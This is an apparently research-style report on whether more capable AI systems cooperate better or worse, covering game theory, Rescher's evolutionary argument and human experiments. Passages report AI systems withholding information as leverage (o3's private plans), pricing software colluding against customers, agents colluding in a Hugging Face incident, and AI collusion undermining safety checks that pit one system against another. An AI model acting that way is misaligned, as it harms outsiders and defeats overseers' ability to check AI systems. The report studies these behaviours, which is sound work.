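# Whether raising AI capability undermines cooperation among AI systems and with people

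## What is meant by capability, cooperation and conflict

AI systems now interact with each other as well as with people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that groups of AI systems already trade in financial markets and advise military commanders. They expect large numbers of personal assistants to follow. How well these groups serve anyone depends both on how capable each system is and on how the systems treat each other and the people around them. The question is whether AI systems become better or worse partners as developers make them more capable.

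Greater reasoning ability could plausibly weaken cooperation or strengthen it. A better reasoner sees private advantage more clearly. It realizes sooner that it would now gain more by breaking a promise than by keeping it, or that it could take a little from a shared resource without anyone noticing. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued along these lines that creatures more intelligent than humans would form a less cohesive society. But a better reasoner also sees joint gains more clearly. It can find a bargain that less capable reasoners would have missed, and it can foresee the harm a feud would do. Intelligence alone does not determine which effect is stronger. That also depends largely on what the agent wants and the situation it is in, and everyday words such as "smart" and "helpful" do not clearly separate intelligence from these other factors.

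### Capability and disposition

Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to work through a problem at length before it answers. "Learned agent" is a wider term for any AI system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. It covers language models and the small networks that researchers train by trial and error inside simple computer games, but not an old chess program whose programmers wrote out its rules of play. Hammond and colleagues reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and concede that the boundary is not always clear.

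Capability means how well a system can achieve a given goal across many tasks. This definition follows *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which looks for common features in a long list of definitions and arrives at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't specify which goals, so a very capable agent might cure a disease or empty a bank account.

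Disposition means what a system tends to do with its capability, such as sharing, keeping promises or exploiting others. An accountant's knowledge of the tax code is a capability. Whether she uses it to file her clients' returns correctly or to hide their income depends on her disposition, which a tax law exam would not reveal. Researchers who test AI systems often use "propensity" to mean much the same thing. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test material for 28 propensities, with separate scales for cooperativeness and competitiveness. An agent can be high on both, as in a team sport, or low on both, if it has no drive to win and prefers to solve problems alone. Regulators use the distinction too. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires them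 to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they look for serious risks.

Some capabilities matter especially for dealing with others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. An agent that understands its partner well can find a deal that suits both, but it can also work out which threat would hurt most. Dafoe and colleagues note that the skills of cooperation are close to those of coercion, and that a group can use them to shut others out.

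### Cooperation, coordination, conflict and collusion

Cooperation means accepting a loss or risk so that the group does better than if each member served only itself. Neighbours who each give up a Saturday to clear a shared drain are cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues define the term more loosely, as finding ways to improve joint welfare. This report uses the narrower definition because the pessimistic argument is about sacrifice, which the looser definition doesn't mention.

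Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of others when all want the same outcome. It can fail even when nobody gains from the failure. For example, if a phone call drops and both people ring back at once, each gets the engaged tone. Hammond and colleagues produced a coordination failure between two AI systems. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the extra training.

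Conflict means that parties fail to reach an available agreement and end up worse off. For example, two siblings who inherit a house could sell it and split the money, but they sue each other instead and lose a third of the money to legal fees. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome among parties whose aims partly differ that could be better for one without being worse for another. Their definition therefore covers an overfished lake as well as a war.

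Collusion is cooperation among some parties that harms outsiders. The standard example is two petrol stations that keep their prices high together, so that drivers pay more. Software can produce the same result without anyone planning it. Hammond and colleagues report that after German stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs in 2017, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. For the group itself, collusion is successful cooperation, and the label depends on who is harmed. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an unsolved problem.

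These distinctions affect what we should expect from greater capability. Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, since everyone involved already wants the same thing. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the problem lies in the agents' aims and greater skill in pursuing those aims may make the outcome worse. But they allow that greater capability could also help in these cases, because capable systems could search a larger space of settlements and monitor the agreements that people reach. These are expectations, not measurements, but they show why a single conclusion about capability and cooperation is unlikely to hold in every case.

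### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes the obstacles to cooperation precisely. Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, where whatever one side gains the other loses. Such situations are rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two moves each. Ranking the outcomes by each player's preferences gives 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest.

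Many of life's other difficulties are social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all lose if nobody cooperates. The most famous is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means serving only themselves. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Since both players can work out that defecting is better either way, both defect and get 1, when they could each have had 3. Neither can then do better by changing only their own choice, and game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

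The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In a repeated game, the same players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, so the case for defection is less simple than in a single round.

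The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players start with 10 units each and decide how much to pay into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who paid in. If everyone pays in everything, the fund of 40 grows to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody pays, each keeps 10. If one player pays nothing while the other three pay in everything, the fund of 30 grows to 48 and each player receives 12. The player who paid nothing also keeps the original 10 and so ends with 22, while the others end with 12. Taking a share of what others contribute without contributing is called free-riding. Each unit paid in returns only 0.4 to the player who paid it (1.6 divided by four), so contributing all 10 leaves a player 6 units worse off whatever the others do, even though it makes the group as a whole 6 units richer.

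People who play this game in laboratories tend to contribute generously at first, but in many experiments free-riding became dominant after several rounds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*. Contributions held up when the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to punish those who had not contributed. This kind of punishment is a sanction, a penalty that one party imposes on another for breaking a rule or norm. The encyclopedia notes that the benefits of punishing exceeded the costs only after many rounds.

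In the stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust rather than a temptation to defect. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. *Social Dilemmas*, an open textbook, ranks the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: sharing the stag, catching a rabbit while the other gets nothing, each catching a rabbit, and waiting for the stag alone. The same four numbers used for the prisoner's dilemma can represent this ranking, with only the two highest payoffs swapped.

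| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

A hunter who is sure the other will go for the stag does best to join in, because 5 beats 3, and one who is sure the other will not turn up does best to chase rabbits, because 1 beats 0. Hunting the stag together and both chasing rabbits are therefore equilibria, and the choice between them depends on what each hunter expects the other to do. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, waiting for the stag is worth 5*p* on average and chasing rabbits is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the stag is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. An agent that can read its partner accurately, and make itself easy to read, therefore has an advantage in a stag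 hunt. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an accurate forecast of the other's move doesn't change the best move, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

### Inability and unwillingness

An agent can fail a partner because it is unable to help or because it is unwilling to. For example, a colleague who never sends a file may have missed the message or may be deliberately withholding the file, and the person waiting can't tell which from its absence alone.

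A group's results can hide the difference between a lack of capability and a lack of cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of one language model worked on tasks that required pieces of information scattered among them. Asking for and sending information were free, the sender kept its own copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple script that asked for everything it lacked, sent whatever others asked for and submitted tasks as soon as they were finished completed about 204 tasks in twenty rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini completed 39% as many, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 31%. From these totals alone, both models look similarly mediocre at cooperating.

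Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request truthfully, so that the model only had to ask and submit, GPT-5-mini rose to 95% and Gemini-2.5-Flash fell to 26%. When software made all the requests and the model only had to decide whether to answer them, GPT-5-mini fell to 19% and Gemini-2.5-Flash rose to 86%. So GPT-5-mini could do the work but held information back, while Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but did its own part badly. The most striking case of withholding was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which reached only 17% of the script's total, against 50% for the smaller o3-mini. Of the private notes o3 wrote before acting, 39% contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage.

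The method is good but not conclusive. In ordinary play o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, yet its score dropped from 50% to 17% once software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues class this as a failure to cooperate, but the model could equally have lost track among so many messages, which would again be inability. Helping also required no sacrifice from the sender, so the experiment did not test cooperation in the full sense. It identified agents that would not help even when they had nothing to lose. Distinguishing inability from unwillingness matters because the remedies differ. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output and raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's by about 10%.

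Cooperative behaviour, like uncooperative behaviour, can have more than one explanation. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish an agent's willingness to cooperate from the conditions that make cooperation possible, such as a channel for messages or a reputation to protect. They placed current models in a simulated economy where each model had to earn credits to pay for its own upkeep and could choose how to divide credits with another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost any partner's credits as highly as its own, and telling it that others would see its choices made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same only when the prompt described the partner as a continuation or copy of itself, or as having similar goals. It was more generous to other partners when its choices were public.

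An observer who saw the two models deal only with their own copies would have found them equally generous and might have expected the same elsewhere. But Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter these models' behaviour. A current language model's disposition is a tendency under particular conditions, and is much less settled than a person's character.

### Three questions in one

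Whether capability undermines cooperation is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

The problem of cooperation among AI systems would remain even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. Two assistants that faithfully serve rival owners would act as rivals too, and Hammond and colleagues stress that matching each system to its own user's aims does not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge.

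Another kind of cooperation is between AI systems and people. The AI system's aims are then in doubt, since its developer may have failed to give it the intended ones. Skill at cooperating with one kind of partner may also not carry over to another. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction.

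The last question is whether cooperation among AI systems can grow at people's expense. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check or challenge another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these methods rely on the systems not working together. Perrault and Wilder discuss a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents appeared to give up their own chances of success to benefit the group. This was good teamwork among the agents, but it was collusion from Hugging Face's point of view.

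## Rescher and the evolutionary case that more intelligence would weaken social bonds

Intelligence is so useful to humans that its limits seem to need explaining. If cleverer people were better at finding food and avoiding danger, natural selection should have made each generation a little cleverer than the last, and it isn't obvious why this would stop at our current level. Perhaps further intelligence had drawbacks. Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, held that creatures more intelligent than humans would form a less cohesive society. If he was right, weaker social bonds would have been one of those drawbacks.

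Rescher (1990) devoted a chapter of *Human Interests* to evolution and intelligence, and treated the subject at greater length in *A Useful Inheritance*, published the same year. The argument below is a reconstruction, not Rescher's own statement. It joins his conclusion to premises that other scholars quote or summarise from his books, and fills in the steps between them.

1. Intelligence is one means of survival among several. Marsonet (2017), in *Pragmatism and Evolutionary Epistemology*, quotes Rescher's description of it as "our functional substitute for the numerousness of termites", the ferocity of lions and the toughness of microorganisms.
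2. Evolution did not have to produce intelligence. Marsonet explains that Rescher saw no purpose in nature that would make minds inevitable. Intelligence arises where it meets a practical need.
3. The world is a package deal. According to Weber, in his review of *Productive Evolution*, a later book by Rescher, connected systems can reach a good balance among their properties but cannot have all of them at the maximum.
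4. Humans survive in groups, so the bonds that hold a group together are part of the package.
5. Beyond some level, more intelligence would loosen those bonds, and the loss would outweigh the gain.

If all five premises are true, we should expect natural selection to have stopped raising intelligence near that level, and creatures well above it would form a worse society. Rescher's commentators support the first three premises, while the other two come from the reconstruction. The argument depends almost entirely on the fifth, because the first four would also be true if human intelligence were limited only by the food a large brain needs.

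Some of Rescher's other ideas give reasons to doubt the fifth premise. According to Weber, he believed that evolution has no purpose but tends towards intelligent beings, because intelligence is the most effective way to survive. Weber also reports his view that humans evolved with more mental capacity than they usually needed, probably because they needed it in times of stress, and that the surplus made imagination and culture possible. Marsonet quotes his comparison with computers, in which biological evolution gave us the hardware and our methods of thinking are software that people deliberately improve and hand on. Rescher's main example of such software was science. Scientists compete for credit, but they also publish openly, share information, and punish plagiarism and forged data. In Weber's summary, these practices reconcile self-interest with cooperation.

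If cooperation depends on rules that people devise, a more intelligent species might devise better ones. Science is a favourable example of such cooperation, though, because scientists choose their profession and can lose it for cheating, whereas nobody chooses which society to be born into.

### Three routes from intelligence to weaker bonds

The passages commentators quote from Rescher leave open how greater intelligence would weaken social bonds. It could make people better at calculating private gain, less dependent on each other, or less willing to follow shared rules. Each possibility depends on different assumptions about what intelligent creatures want and how they live.

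More intelligence might help people cheat for private gain. A clever member of a fishing village, for example, might work out exactly how many extra fish she can take before her neighbours notice. This would weaken the village only if she cares mainly about her own catch and the calculation still favours cheating after she accounts for the risk of losing her neighbours' trust. Immanuel Kant thought that good calculators would decide against cheating. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that even a race of devils could build a state if they were intelligent enough. Each devil would want protection from the others and would see that he had to obey the law to get it.

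In the 2024 magazine essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles objects that Kant's devils would have to be perfectly rational long-term thinkers, and that evolution does not produce perfection. But if a state of devils would break up because they are short-sighted, more intelligence should make it more stable. Miles's better objection is that they would still be devils. They would obey the law only as long as it benefited them, and would look for every occasion when it didn't.

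People could come to need each other less without becoming selfish. Someone who can mend her own roof, set her own broken arm and grow her own food may be fond of her neighbours and still see less and less of them. This possibility is perhaps the closest to Rescher's premises, since he described intelligence as a substitute for strength in numbers. But he was comparing the survival strategies of whole species, so his remark doesn't commit him to the view that an intelligent individual can do without company.

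Greater ability alone also reduces the need for others less than one might expect. Suppose that in an hour Ana can catch six fish or weave three baskets, while Ben can catch one fish or weave one basket. Ana is better at both jobs, but she catches two fewer fish for each basket she weaves, while Ben catches only one fewer. If Ben weaves baskets and sells them to her for one and a half fish each, both end up half a fish better off per basket. Economists call this comparative advantage.

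If Ana becomes ten times better at both jobs, a basket from Ben still saves her half a fish, but she can now catch 60 fish an hour and will hardly notice the saving. So a large gap in ability makes the weaker partner matter less to the stronger one. If Ben also becomes ten times better, he can supply ten times as many baskets, and the trade matters to Ana as much as it did before. Rescher's conclusion was about a whole society of more intelligent creatures, so a gap between its members is an extra assumption.

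More intelligence could weaken shared rules even among people who wish each other well. A driver at a red light at three in the morning, with no other car in sight, may reason that stopping serves no purpose, and she may be right. But the rule is valuable because other people can rely on it, and they can't rely on a rule that every driver reinterprets at every junction. A more intelligent person will find more exceptions and defend them more persuasively. She will also understand better why other people need her to be predictable. How much weight she gives her own judgement depends largely on her disposition, which more intelligence could leave unchanged.

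### Intelligence and group life in animals and people

If intelligence tends to weaken social bonds, some sign of it should appear when we compare species. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's influential account of why primates are clever suggests the opposite. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) begins with a story about Henry Ford, who is said to have sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of his Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins, on which the front wheels pivot, always had years of life left. Ford ordered the company to make them to a lower standard.

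Natural selection likewise tends to remove surplus ability that uses a lot of resources. Apes, however, can solve laboratory problems that seem much harder than anything they face in finding food. Humphrey proposed that they need the extra intellect to deal with each other. An ape depends on its companions for protection and for knowledge of what to eat, but also competes with them for food and mates. Predicting what its companions will do is harder than finding fruit. Humphrey concluded that the main role of creative intellect was to hold society together, which is almost the reverse of Rescher's view.

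Humphrey expected intelligence to reach a limit, which he thought might be social. As each animal became better at outmanoeuvring the others, their disputes would take longer to settle, until they had too little time left to find food. The group could lose this time without breaking up.

His account also implies that if animals use their intellect to outwit each other, each gain in intelligence may benefit the animal that has it and harm the rest. PhilGoetz (2012) compares intelligence to pollution for this reason in *Intelligence as a bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He bases the comparison on an article that modelled increasingly intelligent players in two repeated games, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and each would prefer that the other dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

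The article reported that greater intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and increased it in the snowdrift game. PhilGoetz disputes the second result. He says the article's statistical test ranked the results but ignored the size of the differences between them, so many tiny increases in cooperation outweighed a few large decreases. He reads the article's graph as showing that cooperation fell on average in both games. If he is right, the model supports the pessimistic view more strongly than the article claimed. But the simulated players had none of the laws, friendships and shared customs that hold human groups together.

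Miles makes the most direct biological case that more intelligence would weaken social bonds. He writes that smarter mammal species generally live in smaller groups. Wildebeest cross the Serengeti in tens of thousands, baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzee and bonobo groups rarely exceed a hundred. His explanation is that smarter primates are better at cheating and that small groups give cheats fewer opportunities. Even naked mole-rats, so inbred that average relatedness within a colony is 0.81, live in colonies of at most about three hundred, and the queen usually attacks and kills her rivals.

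These examples do not establish a trend. Miles gives no systematic data, and his species differ in much more than intelligence. Miles himself notes that wildebeest don't have to work together to feed, because they graze rather than hunt. A herd that grazes in the same place needs very little cooperation, so its size is weak evidence of how well its members would cooperate if they had to. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primates and found the opposite pattern. Species in which the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, makes up a larger share of the whole tend to live in larger groups. Later researchers have disputed how much of the difference in brain size comes from group life and how much from diet, but that dispute does not support the claim that clever primates need small groups.

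Humans are also a large exception to any such trend, since we are by far the most intelligent primates and we cooperate in cities and nations. Miles accepts this and calls it a paradox. He believes that once humans had language and shared concepts, culture replaced biology as the basis of group life, and natural selection then stopped making us more intelligent. He infers that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe must also have stopped near an average IQ of 100.

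The inference is weak. Test designers set the average human score at 100 by convention, so the number is not evidence for or against a natural limit. Culture also does not end natural selection, since people whose abilities help them do well within a culture may still leave more children. Even if Miles were right about everything else, he would have shown only that evolution stopped increasing intelligence after large societies appeared, whereas Rescher's conclusion requires that more intelligent people would have broken up those societies.

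The psychologist Steven Pinker sees much less of a paradox in large-scale cooperation among intelligent animals. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he describes humans as specialists in a way of life that combines reasoning about cause and effect with acting together. Knowledge is especially suited to exchange. Unlike a hunter who gives away meat, one who explains how to build a trap keeps what he shares, and his neighbour now owes him a favour. Language makes such exchanges easy, so Pinker expects each increase in know-how to make cooperation more rewarding. His account covers how intelligence and social life could have grown together up to the human level, but it gives no reason to think the benefit would suddenly stop there.

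Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies apes and children, and his colleagues gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children the same range of tests. The chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems about objects, such as finding where something was hidden or choosing a tool that would reach it. The children were far better at learning from a demonstration and at understanding what another person was trying to tell them. So early in life, humans seem to differ from other apes less in general problem-solving than in the skills needed to learn from others.

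These tests do not show that the children were more willing to cooperate, since a swindler also understands people well. But they do suggest that "more intelligence" could mean different things. Creatures that were much better than us at calculating but no better at understanding each other might well find it harder to live together than we do. There is much less reason to expect this if both abilities increased, as they seem to have done in our ancestors. Species also differ in diet, bodies and ways of life, which complicates comparisons between them. Experiments on people of differing intelligence avoid most of those complications.

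### Why evolution might have stopped where it did

Some of the argument's appeal comes from weak reasoning about why evolution did not make us more intelligent. The reasoning is that if more intelligence were a benefit overall, we would already have it, so it must do some harm, and weaker social bonds are a plausible candidate.

Let *B*(*x*) be the advantage in survival and reproduction that an animal gets from intelligence *x*, and *C*(*x*) the disadvantage. Selection tends to increase *x* as long as a little more of it adds more to *B* than to *C*. It stops at the level where the two additions are equal, *B*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*). If humans have reached that level, a little more intelligence would have harmed our ancestors' survival and reproduction as much as it helped. But we can't tell from the equation whether the harm came from, say, losing friends or needing more food.

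The brain's need for food is a serious possible explanation for why people did not evolve to be more intelligent. The economist David Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, notes that the brain accounts for a much larger share of the body's energy use than of its weight. He adds that the advantage of cleverness probably shrinks as clever people become more common, so at some point the benefit of a further increase would just equal its biological burden.

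The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig emphasise drawbacks within the mind, where improving one ability can damage another. A person who remembers every detail may struggle to see what different cases have in common, and a drug that helps distracted people concentrate can make others perform worse. Drawbacks of either kind could have stopped the growth of intelligence even if greater intelligence had no effect on social bonds.

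Using social harm to explain why evolution stopped has a more basic difficulty. Natural selection among individuals depends on what a trait does for the individual that carries it, but the harm in Rescher's conclusion falls on society. Suppose greater intelligence lets one member of a group of 100 gain 5 units of food by cheating, and the cheating makes the group lose 10 units in total, spread equally over all 100 members. The cheat gains 5 units and loses 0.1, so she will probably leave more descendants, and the trait spreads. Once all 100 members have it, each gains 5 units and loses 10, and everyone is worse off than if nobody had it.

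So if intelligence did weaken society in this way, selection among individuals would have carried it past the point where the harm began. We then couldn't infer from evolution having stopped somewhere that it had stopped before that point. PhilGoetz has this situation in mind when he compares intelligence to pollution. Miles's own examples fit it too, since in his account chimpanzees became better at cheating and their groups shrank, rather than the group's needs limiting how clever they became.

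A defender of the argument could reply in two ways. First, groups with too many clever cheats might have died out while more cohesive groups survived, so that selection among groups held intelligence down. Some biologists, including David Sloan Wilson, think selection among groups played a large part in human evolution. Miles, however, considers selection among individuals stronger in almost every situation, because it works faster and is harder to subvert. Second, people may have recognised the cleverest cheats and shut them out, so that cheating harmed the cheats themselves. This could have happened, but it would have penalised cheating rather than intelligence, since an intelligent person who kept her promises would have lost nothing.

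The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggest a more general way to judge such cases, which is to ask why evolution hasn't already made an improvement before we try to make it ourselves. They describe three kinds of answer that would leave room for improvement. Conditions may have changed, so that a drawback that mattered to our ancestors no longer does. For example, a bigger appetite was dangerous when food was scarce but matters little to someone who lives near a supermarket. Evolution may also have favored what helped pass on genes, which is often different from what is good for people or their societies. Or evolution may have been unable to reach the improvement, because it works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears.

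All three answers are plausible for intelligence, and none involves social bonds. So the fact that evolution has not produced more intelligent creatures doesn't alone show that they would get on badly, though the three answers don't show that they would get on well either.

Even if social bonds did limit human intelligence, they did so under particular conditions. Hauptli (1994), in *Rescher's Unsuccessful Evolutionary Argument*, criticises another argument in *A Useful Inheritance*, that a world where intelligence evolves must be orderly enough for intelligent creatures to understand. One of his objections applies equally well here. A trait's survival is evidence that it was useful, or at least did little harm, in one past environment. He remarks that we may learn something from our tonsils about how the world used to be, but nothing about how it is now.

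For most of human history that environment was a small band of people who knew each other well and had no courts, police or written contracts. A few exceptionally shrewd members might have been enough to break up such a band, though they could be harmless in a society that can enforce its agreements. On the other hand, a clever cheat may have had fewer chances in a small band, where everyone watched everyone else, than in a modern city full of strangers who will never meet again.

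## Whether more intelligent people cooperate more

Researchers can test how well people reason, have them play games for money and see whether the better reasoners cooperate more. Most of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can give up a small gain now to keep a partner's goodwill. In those games more intelligent people have usually cooperated more, the opposite of what we would expect from Rescher's conclusion.

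### From universities to pairs of players

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points higher their university's average score was on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

Jones's comparison of universities can't isolate the effect of intelligence, because universities with high average scores may also have richer students, or students who expect to meet again after the experiment. Jones also used each university's average score, not the scores of the students who played.

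Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel tested the players themselves with Raven's matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. A pair's average score helped predict whether both partners cooperated, and high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round. Anomaly and Jones (2020), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, counted four experiments that compared a pair's average intelligence with its cooperation. The correlation was positive in all four and statistically significant in three. They stress that the finding concerns pairs, since one intelligent player can't keep cooperation going with a partner who keeps defecting.

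### Where groups sorted by intelligence diverged

The most detailed evidence comes from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which reports experiments with 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiments, participants took an intelligence test one day and returned on another to play with people with similar scores. The experimenters didn't tell them how they had been sorted, and only one or two of the roughly 100 they asked afterwards guessed.

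In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 48 points each and two defectors 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, players had a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner, so partnerships lasted four rounds on average before everyone changed partners. For roughly the first 20 rounds, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated equally often. Their cooperation rates then gradually diverged, until the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

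Other groups played the stag hunt or the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. If they agreed on an outcome, the player who preferred it earned 48 and the other earned 25. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. The fair solution is to take turns getting the preferred outcome. Proto and colleagues also devised a variant in which both players could accept a compromise worth 48 each, but either could earn 52 by breaking it.

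| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from breaking a successful pattern | Did the groups diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 points | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 75% | 4 points | Yes |
| Stag hunt | 75% | None | No |
| Battle of the sexes | 75% | None | Hardly: high scorers took turns more often, but earned about the same |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 points | No, apart from one high-scoring session |

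The groups differed when a player had to pass up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later. In the longer prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperative partner brought 2 extra points immediately but put 23 points at risk in every later round. Low scorers made this mistake more often. Proto and colleagues compare it to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can repeat a rule but fails to apply it.

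These lapses were rare. On average across all players, they defected after about 2.5% of the rounds in which both had cooperated. But if both partners lapse that often, cooperation will break down in about one in seven four-round partnerships. The injured partner usually retaliates and may trust the next partner less, so small differences in reliability can lead to large differences in cooperation.

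Calling these defections errors assumes that the players wanted to earn as much as possible over the whole game. An impatient player who preferred 2 points now would also defect. Anomaly and Jones cite many studies in which people with higher test scores place more weight on the future, so impatience may explain part of the gap. There is less evidence that the low scorers were more selfish. They started out just as cooperative, and in a questionnaire they were about as likely as high scorers to say that they cooperated because it was right or made them feel good.

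High scorers didn't cooperate unconditionally. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. In the longer game, high scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a defector. Their intelligence made them more responsive to incentives, which favoured cooperation in the longer game.

Proto and colleagues also sorted some participants by personality. Groups of more agreeable people cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round with a partner, but the difference shrank as play went on, and intelligence mattered more for sustaining cooperation. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperating exposed them to a partner's defection.

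### What happened in mixed groups

People usually deal with others of differing intelligence, so *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. Its 214 participants in Heidelberg played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Mixing raised average cooperation and earnings. Over the first 20 partnerships, low scorers grouped together cooperated about 22% less often than people in mixed groups, and high scorers grouped together about 10% more often. After that, the high scorers' advantage disappeared, but the low scorers' disadvantage remained.

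Mixing mainly benefited the low scorers, who learned to cooperate sooner. High scorers did somewhat worse in mixed groups than in separated ones, and were less likely to resume cooperating there after a partner's one-sided defection.

The same paper uses a mathematical model to suggest a reason. Players gradually adopt whichever strategy is earning the most. One strategy always defects, another copies the partner's last move, and a third cooperates until the partner defects and then never cooperates again. When players make more errors in carrying out their strategies, the population shifts towards the harsher ones, including always defecting. So a capable player may become less forgiving because the people around her are less reliable, even though her aims haven't changed.

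Knowing about a difference in ability can also reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted partners of lower ability less. In a battle of the sexes game where the two outcomes were not very unequal, high scorers tried to force the one they preferred, which reduced coordination. These results are the closest in this research to Rescher's worry, but they came from a gap in ability between partners rather than from high ability in everyone.

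### Does thinking longer make people selfish?

A well-known set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported ten studies in which people who decided faster were more cooperative. This correlation doesn't show that speed caused the cooperation, so they also set time limits in a public goods game with four anonymous players. Participants who had to choose within 10 seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least that long.

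Rand and colleagues' explanation is called the social heuristics hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people cooperate in the laboratory out of habit, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. If they stop to think, they notice that this game is different and that they can keep their money without suffering for it later.

The effect of time pressure did not replicate well. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 repetitions of one of these experiments, each with its methods fixed in advance. When the analysis included everyone, hurried participants contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original experiment by Rand and colleagues, hurried participants contributed 8.6 points more, but with only 211 participants, a difference of that size could have been due to chance.

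The effect reappeared, at about 10 points, when the replicators excluded everyone who had broken the time limit. But that excluded the roughly two thirds of hurried participants who had missed the deadline, which undid the random assignment that made the groups comparable. Those who met the deadline may have been more generous to begin with, or may have understood the game better or worse than the rest.

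Hurried people may also contribute by mistake. In a public goods game the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so almost any misunderstanding looks like generosity. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, designed an experiment to address this problem because they suspected that time pressure could add to the confusion.

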